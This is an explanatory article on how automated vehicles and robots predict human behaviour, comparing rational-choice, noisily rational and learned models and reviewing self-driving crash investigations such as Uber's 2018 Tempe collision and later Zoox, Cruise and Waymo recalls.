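# Predicting what people will do: assuming rational choice, modelling human bias, and the cost of each

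## How a machine can model what a person will do

Human behaviour prediction means estimating what a person will do next from what a machine can observe about them. An automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver) does this continually for every pedestrian, cyclist and driver nearby. A robot arm at a shared workbench must predict where its human partner will reach, and a program that advises people or bargains with them must predict what they will choose. Because no sensor measures intentions, every forecast rests on assumptions about people. Engineers either write these assumptions in by hand or have a program learn them from records of past behaviour. One long-standing assumption, from economics, is that people choose well, given what they want. Psychologists have spent decades cataloguing the ways people choose badly, and some engineers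 model those mistakes instead.

### From observation to plan

A woman is standing at a zebra crossing as a car approaches at 50 km/h. The car is 64 metres away, so it will reach her in about 4.6 seconds if it holds its speed. Its sensors measure where she is, how fast she is moving and perhaps which way she is looking. The software uses these measurements to compute a forecast, which lists things she might do and the probability of each. Planning software then compares the manoeuvres open to the car, such as holding speed, easing off or braking, and discards any that are too risky. The cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new measurements.

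People must decide how much risk to accept. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) set the limit at a 1% chance of collision for a small drone flying around a walking person. To plan from a forecast, their software assigns a probability to each move the person could make now and works out where each move would put her. It repeats the calculation from each of those places to map where she may be at every later moment. A flight path is acceptable if the chance of collision, calculated from this map, is within the limit.

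Suppose the same limit applies to the car, and that the car will hit her if she steps out and it has not slowed. The source of the forecast then matters a great deal, because the car will slow down if the forecast chance of her stepping out is 10%, but drive on at full speed if it is 0.5%.

### Best choices and noisy choices

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20, which has an expected value of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero. A rational-choice model forecasts what a person will do by assuming they pick the action with the highest expected value for their own goals, whatever those are.

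Suppose waiting at the crossing is worth 0 points to the pedestrian (all the numbers here are invented). Crossing at once gains her 2 points in saved time if all goes smoothly, but loses her 28 if she has misjudged the gap and has to run, which happens one time in ten. The expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 28 = −1, so the rational-choice forecast is that she waits, with a probability of 100%. If she then steps out, she has done something to which the car's software assigned zero probability.

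Hardly anyone who builds robots wants a forecast that brittle, and the usual repair is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality or, in economics, quantal response. Better actions are more likely, but errors occur at random. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), and dividing by the total over all the available actions makes the probabilities add up to one:

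$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, V(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta \, V(a'))}$$

Here V(a) is the expected value of action a, and β is the rationality coefficient, the number that sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At zero she chooses at random. As β grows without limit the formula turns back into the rational-choice model. For the pedestrian, whose two options lie one point apart, it gives these forecasts:

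| β | She waits | She steps out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

With a 1% limit on risk, the car slows for her at β = 2 but not at β = 5, even though her goals and the street are the same. The size of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the values, because doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β.

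Part of the formula's appeal is convenience, since one adjustable number, β, covers everything from random to perfect choice. A stronger reason to use it is that it can be derived from more general principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions a derivation from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects, from all the probability distributions that fit certain facts about observed behaviour, the one that assumes least beyond those facts. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another derivation, which starts with a person who is at first indifferent between the options and can put only limited effort into finding out which is best. That person does best by choosing according to the formula, with β representing the effort available.

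### The 50% limit

The random errors in this model always lean towards the better option. Let the better of two options exceed the worse by an amount Δ. The formula then reduces to

$$P(\text{worse}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta \Delta)}$$

Since β is never negative and Δ is positive, the exponential is at least 1 and the denominator is at least 2, so the probability of the worse option is at most one half. It equals one half only when β = 0. With more options, the same limit applies to every action worse than the best, because no action can be more probable than a better one.

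Now suppose that 70 out of 100 people at this crossing step out when they should wait, because they all misjudge the gap in the same way. Any β above zero puts the forecast that a person will step out below 50%, so the best fit is β = 0, which gives a forecast of exactly 50%. Ten thousand more records with the same pattern would not change that. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) note in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that the closest the noisily rational model can get to a person who chooses badly is to make all actions equally likely. If the software uses the same β in other situations, it will also predict a 50% chance that a person walks in front of a lorry ten metres away.

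A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can make it match the person's real behaviour. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) expect this to be normal for models that treat people as pursuing a goal.

There are two ways around the 50% ceiling, and both have drawbacks. The first is to split "step out" into "step out and walk straight" and "step out and walk diagonally", and give both the same value. Together they can reach two thirds, but the forecast then depends on how a programmer divides up the options, even though the pedestrian hasn't changed. The second is to let the software adjust the values to fit the records, since the limit holds only for values that the engineer has fixed in advance. At β = 1, the software can forecast 70% by setting the value of crossing 0.85 points above that of waiting. The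 forecast is now right at this crossing, but the explanation is wrong, because it implies that people enjoy stepping out in front of cars when in fact they misjudged the gap. At a crossing where they see the traffic better, the forecast will also be wrong. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, add that if the values are flexible enough to fit anything, the method amounts to imitating the records and loses the advantages of assuming rationality.

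The usual version of the noisily rational model has trouble with habit. For example, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. If her goal and the value of each route are already settled, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day, as confidently as on the first, because it treats each day's error as independent of the others.

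### Limited minds, regular errors and records of behaviour

Economists' "economic man" knows his options clearly, has stable preferences and can calculate which option serves them best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wanted to replace him with someone who has the information and computing power people actually have. This is called bounded rationality, which means choice limited by attention, time, information or the number of options a person can consider. Simon's best-known suggestion was that people stop looking once they find something good enough. A man selling his house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out the best price he could get. Simon tried a similar shortcut on chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ continuations, but by searching only for clearly winning ones,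 he had fewer than 100 to examine.

A systematic bias is a departure from rational choice in a predictable direction, so it does not average out. For example, if two cars will arrive in the same number of seconds, pedestrians are more willing to cross in front of the faster one, which is further away. They have the same time to cross in both cases, and the faster car would hit them harder. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in data from 20 people who faced cars travelling at 25 or 50 km/h in virtual reality. When the car was 4.6 seconds away, people decided to cross significantly sooner if it was the faster one. The share of people who chose to cross was also higher for the faster car, but the difference was too small to rule out chance in a group of this size. Larger bodies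 of earlier work had already reported this increase with speed.

It is not clear that this speed effect should be called a bias. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on modelling investors, divides human failings into bounded behaviour, which shows up as random error, and biased behaviour, which departs from the best choice in a consistent direction. The pedestrian data are hard to classify this way. Wang and colleagues built a simulated pedestrian who estimates a car's position less reliably at a distance and dislikes seeing a vehicle grow rapidly in view. They then had a program find the best way for this pedestrian to behave by trial and error. The speed effect appeared even though nobody had programmed it in as a mistake. It is an error compared with what a perfect observer would do, but it may be close to the best that human eyes allow. The distinction hardly matters for predicting whether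 someone will step out, since the error has the same direction either way, but it matters a good deal for inferring what the pedestrian cares about from how she crosses, or for predicting what she will do in fog.

The alternative is a learned predictor, a model fitted to records of behaviour with no built-in assumption about goals or rationality. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, behaviour cloning, in which engineers collect pairs of situations and actions and adjust a neural network until its outputs are, on average, as close as possible to what people did. Other versions use a road user's recent movements and the layout of the street to predict several possible paths, with a probability for each. The 50% limit does not apply to learned predictors. If 70 people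 in 100 step out, the network can learn to predict 70% without a theory of why they do. Learned predictors are weak on what the records leave out. Rahmani and colleagues report that these predictors still do poorly on rare and dangerous events and carry over badly to other regions and driving cultures.

### The case for each approach

The main argument for assuming that people are rational is that it helps when data on their behaviour is scarce. Nearly all pedestrians want to cross the road without being hit, even at a junction that no one has ever filmed. An engineer who builds that wish into a model has only a few numbers left to estimate, and can do so from little data. Laidlaw and Dragan, who otherwise criticise the noisily rational model, grant that goal-based models tend to transfer more easily to new surroundings. Crude assumptions also avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. The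 Stanford Encyclopedia reports that when the data set is small, formulas that give every clue equal weight commonly predict better than carefully fitted ones, although nobody believes equal weights are correct.

The opposing argument is that regular errors help predict behaviour, so a model shouldn't treat them as noise. Someone who knows that pedestrians rely too much on a car's distance when deciding whether to cross can predict that more of them will step in front of fast cars, even at a new crossing. This is the advantage of modelling a specific bias over fitting a neural network to records of behaviour. The model still assumes that people pursue a goal, but includes the way they fall short of it. Prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains, is the best-known source of such biases. However, somebody has to know which bias is at work,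 and each bias adds parameters to estimate. A bias measured in one setting may also be weaker or absent in another, in which case the more complex model predicts worse than the simpler one.

Whether to assume that people are rational depends largely on how much data there is and how different the machine's conditions will be from those in which the data was collected. The case for assuming rationality is weak for a car that stays in one city and has millions of recorded crossings from there to learn from. It is much stronger for a robot meeting a stranger in an unfamiliar building.

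### Rational people who break rules and do not give way

People can be rational without behaving well. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, his 1992 Nobel lecture, the economist Gary Becker recalled running late as he drove to Columbia University to examine a student. He weighed the chance of a parking ticket and the size of the fine against the price of a car park, and parked illegally on the street. The rational-choice model predicts this offence. Becker also insisted that rational people need not be selfish, and that many obey the law even when they could profit from breaking it without being caught. Knowing that someone is rational is therefore not enough to predict whether they will obey the law. The rule-following assumption, that people keep to traffic law or custom, is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

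A model can assume that people act rationally without assuming that they will give way. One of the simulated drivers in the study by Swamy and colleagues wants to stay in front of the automated car, plans every move to that end, and will not make room. The drone software used by Fisac and colleagues assumes that a walking person heads sensibly for a destination, but it does not count on her to cooperate, so the drone alone is responsible for keeping clear.

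At the zebra crossing, the software may assume that the woman will wait because the gap is too short, that she will use the crossing rather than the road twenty metres further on, or that she will hurry or stop if the car keeps coming. A better model of human bias improves only the first of these assumptions.

### What a poor forecast costs

Bad assumptions about people cause several kinds of problems, and so does the effort of avoiding them. These problems often affect people other than those who made the assumptions.

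- Overconfident prediction gives too little probability to what the person then does. It can end in a collision, and on the road the pedestrian or cyclist is usually the one who gets hurt.
- Overcaution means braking, waiting or detouring for actions that people rarely take. Passengers lose time, and a car that stops hard for a pedestrian who was only looking at her phone may be hit from behind. Carried far enough it brings the machine to a halt: Fisac and colleagues point out that a forecast which gives some probability to nearly every place can leave a robot almost nowhere to go.
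- Data cost money and time to collect, and the most useful records are of dangerous moments, which no one can ethically stage. Wang and colleagues call it almost impossible to gather enough under all possible road conditions.
- Overfitting happens when a model matches accidental features of its records and then fails on new cases. It threatens large networks, and also small models that a robot keeps re-estimating from a few seconds of watching one person.
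- Wrong conclusions about what people want follow when software works backwards from behaviour to goals and mistakes an error for a preference. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model cannot explain what people do when their goal is known, it cannot recover the right goal from what they do. A machine that then sets out to help will help with the wrong thing.

Setting β involves a tradeoff between the first two of these. A high value makes the car drive assertively around everyone, and a low value makes it drive hesitantly around everyone, including the great majority who would have waited anyway.

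The most accurate forecast is often, but not always, the best one for planning. Suppose a car slows down whenever the forecast risk is above 1%. Forecasts of 5% and 40% lead to the same decision, despite the large difference between them. Forecasts of 0.8% and 1.2% are much closer, but only the second makes the car slow down. Standard accuracy scores don't reflect this. A common one measures the average distance between a road user's predicted and actual positions, and it counts a metre of error behind the car the same as a metre in front of it. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) compared such scores with how well simulated cars then drove, and found a substantial mismatch. In one comparison, larger prediction errors went together with better driving.

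The planner may also be too weak to use a good forecast. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave the true future movements of everyone around the car to systems that combine prediction and planning. The systems' plans did not improve, and in one case a leading planner still produced a path that ended in a collision. The paper recommends focusing on generating better candidate manoeuvres and using predictions to check them for collisions. A flawed planner can even do better with a wrong forecast if the two errors offset each other.

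Better predictions can improve planning. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) replaced a crude predictor, which assumed that every vehicle keeps its present speed and rate of turn, with a learned one, and planning improved significantly. But planning with the learned predictor worked about as well as planning with the true recorded future. Moving from a bad forecast to a decent one may improve planning more than moving from a decent one to a perfect one. Even a perfect record can mislead a planner, because it shows how people responded to what the car did at the time. If the new plan has the car braking where it originally kept going, a pedestrian at a crossing may act differently than in the recording.

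## Collisions in which self-driving cars misjudged other road users

One of the best-documented failures to predict a person's movements happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it happened, but the automated driving system did not slow down for her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's recorded data to reconstruct its predictions moment by moment in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

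Much less public information is available about later crashes. Most of it is in recall notices a few pages long, in which companies tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, what was wrong with their products. A recall of an automated driving system is usually a software update that the company has already installed.

### How Uber's software forecast a path

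Uber's software classified each object its sensors detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It then generated several possible paths for the object, based on its typical goal and its tracking history (where the sensors had already detected it). For example, the typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane.

This is simpler than a rational-choice model. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software calculated what a road user stood to gain or lose from each action. It assigned a standard goal to each type of object in each type of place. For vehicles and bicycles, that goal was roughly what the rules of the road require, so Uber's engineers had in effect built in the assumption that drivers and cyclists follow those rules.

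The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross by projecting her observed speed and direction forwards, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical study behind the main report, the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

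The woman crossed about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The central median had signs against crossing there, but its decorative brick paving looked like a path.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was doing about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane, just under the speed limit. The woman was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
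|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
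| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it lost her tracking history, so it forecast that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the software combined that history with the typical goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and forecast that she would travel up the left lane. Although she was walking across the road the whole time, the software never forecast that she would continue.

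At 1.5 seconds the software, now treating her as a stationary object, planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking towards that side, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

A much simpler forecast, extending her path in a straight line, would have been more accurate. The NTSB's measurements place her about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and, going by the lane widths, about 6 metres from it at 3.9 seconds, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would be about 13 metres from the kerb, inside the right-hand lane, when the car arrived. This calculation uses only her earlier positions, which the sensors had measured but the software had disregarded, and assumes nothing about whether she was rational, law-abiding or likely to give way.

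### The one-second pause before braking

When the software finally forecast a collision, the car did not brake. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, a feature called action suppression prevented braking for one second while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator in the driver's seat could take over during that second, but she received no alert that it had begun.

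If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision once the second was up, the system braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the car might have made extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. Such manoeuvres are a real risk of overcaution, but action suppression delayed the response to real hazards just as much as to imaginary ones. At 44 mph, a car travels about 20 metres in a second.

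The pause probably did less harm than the forecasts that came before it. Going by the recorded speeds, the car had about 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency. If it had started braking immediately, within Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same rough calculation would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. To avoid hitting her, the car needed to start slowing earlier, when the software was still forecasting a clear lane.

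Uber also dropped action suppression after the crash, and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased as a result. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, after restarting on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices. False alarms are less likely and less dangerous under those conditions than at 45 mph in Tempe.

### What the safety board blamed

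The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than the forecast, and attributed that failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds after the car left the bend before the crash site.

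The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to deal with the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works. It also listed as contributing factors that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with that system active. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

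The software's forecast still mattered, because the operator was there to catch errors like this one. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. The operators' training covered jaywalkers, but the software had no goal to assign to them.

Perception failed first, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about why. In one passage it attributes the misclassification to her being away from a crosswalk, but in its analysis it treats classification and the missing jaywalking goal as separate problems. The analysis fits the rest of its account better, because the software could identify pedestrians but had no explicit goal for them in the middle of a block. The assumption that road users follow the rules then made things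 worse. If software classifies a person as a bicycle and predicts that bicycles will keep to their lanes, it will forecast that she stays out of the car's way.

Uber changed the software to forecast jaywalking and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It then ran the crash data through a later version, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied, and the later version included other changes, so we can't tell from the result how much any one change helped.

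### A bus that did not give way

On 14 February 2016, two years before the Tempe crash, one of Google's self-driving cars had a much gentler collision in Mountain View, California. The car had pulled over to the right side of a wide lane to prepare for a turn, and stopped because there were sandbags around a storm drain. After waiting for some traffic to pass, it edged back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of a bus going past at 15 mph.

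Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), written when the company was still Google's self-driving car project, explains that the software had detected the bus but predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. Google supposed that the bus driver expected the car to stay put.

The car's software wrongly assumed that the bus driver would yield. The driver was not necessarily irrational, or even careless, because someone who thinks a nearly stationary car will wait has a good reason to keep going. A forecast that assumed rational choice could have predicted this if it had accounted for what the driver probably believed about the car. Google accepted some of the responsibility and adjusted its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. The new rule describes a pattern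 of behaviour without explaining it, and it could be wrong in places where bus drivers yield more often.

The test driver made the same mistake, so an experienced person looking at the same bus would have approved the manoeuvre. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge forecasts by how well they match human expectations.

### A speeding car in a turning lane

On 3 June 2022 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, began a left turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow to protect it. An oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked hard in the junction to avoid a front-end collision. The other car then left the turning lane, drove straight on and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

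The rule-following assumption failed here. A car in a right-turn lane should turn right, and nearly all do. But the software had evidence that this driver was not following the rules, because the car was going 15 mph over the limit. It would also have had to slow down a good deal to turn. Someone who speeds along a turning lane may well be using it to pass other traffic. That could be rational in the economist's sense, like Becker's illegal parking, and predicting it would not have required a model of human bias.

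Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) defends the forecast as reasonable and points out that the police considered the other driver most at fault. It also states that this was the only such incident in over 123,560 driverless turns of this type. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about one in 22,000 turns and one in 5 million. The total also includes all the turns in which nobody was speeding along the wrong lane. Cruise doesn't report how often the forecast was right when somebody was, which is the figure needed to judge it.

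Cruise said the software had to choose between two risks and braked because that seemed less likely to end in a serious crash. If the other car had turned, stopping would have been the right decision. After the crash, Cruise suspended these turns across its fleet. In July it released an update that it said would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. It filed the recall, which covered 80 systems, after NHTSA suggested that this was the proper way to inform the public.

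### A car that stopped after all

The Google software wrongly predicted that another driver would yield. A robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, crashed in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 after its software wrongly predicted that another driver would not yield.

An empty Zoox robotaxi was approaching a passenger car that was slowly pulling out of a driveway at right angles to the road. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep coming, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered right. Instead, the car stopped to let it pass. The company said the robotaxi then braked hard but could not avoid hitting the car, Shepardson reports in *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash*. Nobody was hurt.

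In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blames a collision on an "inaccurately confident prediction" about the other vehicle. It was sensible to forecast that a car nosing out of a driveway might pull out, but the Zoox vehicle was too confident in that forecast and planned a path that was safe only if the car did so.

Suppose a planner accepts at most a 1% chance of collision, and steering right is safe if the other car pulls out but causes a crash if it stops. (Zoox has not published its own figures.) If the software puts the chance of the car pulling out at 99.5%, the planner can steer right. At 90%, steering right carries a 10% chance of collision, ten times the limit, so the planner has to look for a move that is safe whether the car pulls out or stops, such as braking earlier and staying in its lane.

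Assuming that other drivers will never give way is therefore cautious when a self-driving car responds by waiting, but not when it swerves into the space it expects the other driver to leave.

Zoox found that the problem arose only above 40 mph. At lower speeds a car has more time to correct a bad forecast and needs less road to stop. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², a car takes about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph and 9 metres from 25 mph. Zoox therefore put its driverless cars back on slower routes while it worked on a fix, but kept them off the faster ones in Las Vegas. The recall covered 270 vehicles, all of which had the new software by 17 April.

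### Braking too hard for cyclists and motorcyclists

Less than two months before that recall, Zoox had filed another for the opposite fault. Its cars had been braking too hard for people who posed little danger, and motorcyclists had hit the cars from behind.

Zoox described two of these crashes to the regulator. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another test car and moved from its left to its right. The software incorrectly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car.

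The recall notice identified two triggers. Claims Journal (2025) reported that one was a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the Zoox car's light had just turned green. The software presumably gave too much weight to the cyclist riding out in front of the car, and too little to the cyclist following the rules or yielding. The other trigger was a motorcyclist or cyclist approaching fast. In San Francisco the software predicted the rider's path incorrectly, and may have underestimated how well someone weaving through traffic can avoid a car moving steadily. Braking was a particularly poor response to a rider coming from behind, because it closed the gap faster.

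NHTSA analysed hard braking by Zoox's system and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the cars had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user (someone without a vehicle body to protect them, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist), and three resulted in injury. In these cases overcaution did more physical harm than the overconfident forecast in Las Vegas a year later. It also shifted danger from one person to another in the April 24 crash, when the software braked to protect a cyclist and a motorcyclist was hurt.

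Zoox at first disagreed that there was a defect. It argued that the crashes were not severe and that the situations behind them were unlikely, and it reported no further cases after 28 April 2024. NHTSA held that unnecessary hard braking increases the risk of a rear-end collision. Neither document gives the distance the cars had driven, so readers cannot work out how often this happened per mile or how many people the same caution may have protected.

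Rear-end collisions were common in Uber's fleet too. Excluding the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures don't separate out the collisions that followed an unnecessary stop, and human drivers also rear-end cars that brake for good reasons.

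Self-driving cars can brake unnecessarily because they mismeasure where other road users are, a problem that a better model of human behaviour would not fix. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* attributed unexpected braking partly to the cars' sensors, which became less precise when other road users followed very closely.

The situations behind Zoox's two recalls needed corrections in opposite directions, which also shows the limits of using a single setting for caution, such as one value of the rationality coefficient β for everyone. Lowering β would have spread the forecast for the car in the driveway over more outcomes, which might have helped. But it would also have made the cyclist at the crosswalk look less predictable, and the cars were already braking too hard for cyclists.

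### Why better models of bias would have helped little

Most of these crashes were not failures to model human bias. Neither investigators nor the company found in any of them that the software had mistaken somebody's predictable error of judgement for rational choice.

The Tempe collision comes closest to being a case for modelling human bias. The NTSB could not determine whether the woman failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her, but it thought the high level of methamphetamine in her blood might explain her decision to cross. A model of how people misjudge gaps in traffic might have helped to predict that she would step into the road. But she was already in the road when the sensors first detected her, so the software only had to predict that she would keep walking steadily.

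Some forecasting failures come from errors about how vehicles bend and turn, or about what the sensors can see, rather than about human choice. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix, a few minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may incorrectly predict how a vehicle towed in this way will move. Earlier that year, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The rear half of the bus had hidden the front half from the sensors, and the software kept predicting the bus's movement from the expected motion of the front half.

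These crashes don't prove that modelling bias is useless on the road. Recalls start from crashes and complaints, so they are poor evidence of the benefits of a good forecast. If software correctly predicts that pedestrians will step out sooner in front of faster cars, and slows down for them, nobody files a report. Companies also write the recall notices themselves, usually with only a few sentences about the cause, and they have reason to stress how unusual the situation was. Only Uber's forecasting method is public in any detail. Still, the changes that would have helped most in these crashes are fairly simple, such as keeping a record of where someone has been and not planning as though a 90% chance were a certainty.

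### Recalls and investigations in 2026

Most recalls in 2026 have concerned problems other than misjudging road users. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems in May because its cars might drive into standing water, according to the NHTSA letter. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* describes a car that entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two Waymo recalls in November over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. NHTSA is investigating a January collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV.

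The case closest to a failed forecast of other drivers' behaviour involves Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas with an operator in the driver's seat. In May, NHTSA opened an investigation (*Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026) into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles or their paths, and failing to slow for vehicles entering their lane. The cars also hit stationary objects, which misjudging human behaviour can't explain. NHTSA wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" as well as insufficient competence.

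Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. It reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its system could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence" and without properly yielding to vehicles in the next lane. The wording resembles Zoox's, but Avride applies it to the manoeuvre, not to a prediction. The public documents don't show whether the software forecast that other drivers would make room, failed to detect them, or made a good forecast but planned badly.

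Avride responded with updates that restricted sideways manoeuvres and prevented the car from changing lanes when the software identified a potential conflict. A later update, which the company was still installing in August, warns the operator when a sideways manoeuvre might cause a collision.

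## Merging in front of a driver assumed to be rational

In 2016, Google's software predicted that a bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) proposed a planner that calculates how another driver will respond to each move the car might make, based on what that driver has to gain or lose. The car can then choose a move for the response it will provoke, such as merging in front of someone because braking is in that person's interest.

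Most planners forecast where other drivers will go and then look for a path that keeps out of their way, which can make a car too cautious. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes cars that never merge onto a highway and cars that get stuck at four-way stops. If a planner predicts that every driver in a busy lane will hold a steady speed, it finds no gap to merge into. But a gap may open once the car starts to merge.

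### The driver's best response

Game theory can model two parties who each react to the other, but Dragan gives several reasons for not using a full game here. It takes too much computing, and people don't reason that way in everyday tasks. A game between parties with different goals also tends to have many equilibria (pairs of plans in which neither side would gain by changing its own plan), and the car can't determine which one the driver has in mind.

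Sadigh and colleagues simplify the game by having the car move first. The driver treats the car's plan as settled and responds in whatever way is best for the driver:

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R(x, u_R, u_H^*(u_R))$$

Here x is the current position and speed of both vehicles, u_R is the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and u_H is the driver's. The rewards R_R and R_H measure how well things go for the car and the driver. The first line gives the driver's best response to a particular plan, and the second picks the plan that gives the car the highest reward once the driver has responded. This is a nested optimisation, because the software has to solve the driver's problem for each plan it considers for the car.

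Suppose the car gets 5 points for merging ahead if the driver brakes, −100 if the driver doesn't, and 2 for waiting (all numbers here are invented). Once the car has merged, the driver loses 1 point by braking and 50 by keeping speed. The planner therefore predicts that the driver will brake, and it chooses merging, for 5 points, over waiting, for 2.

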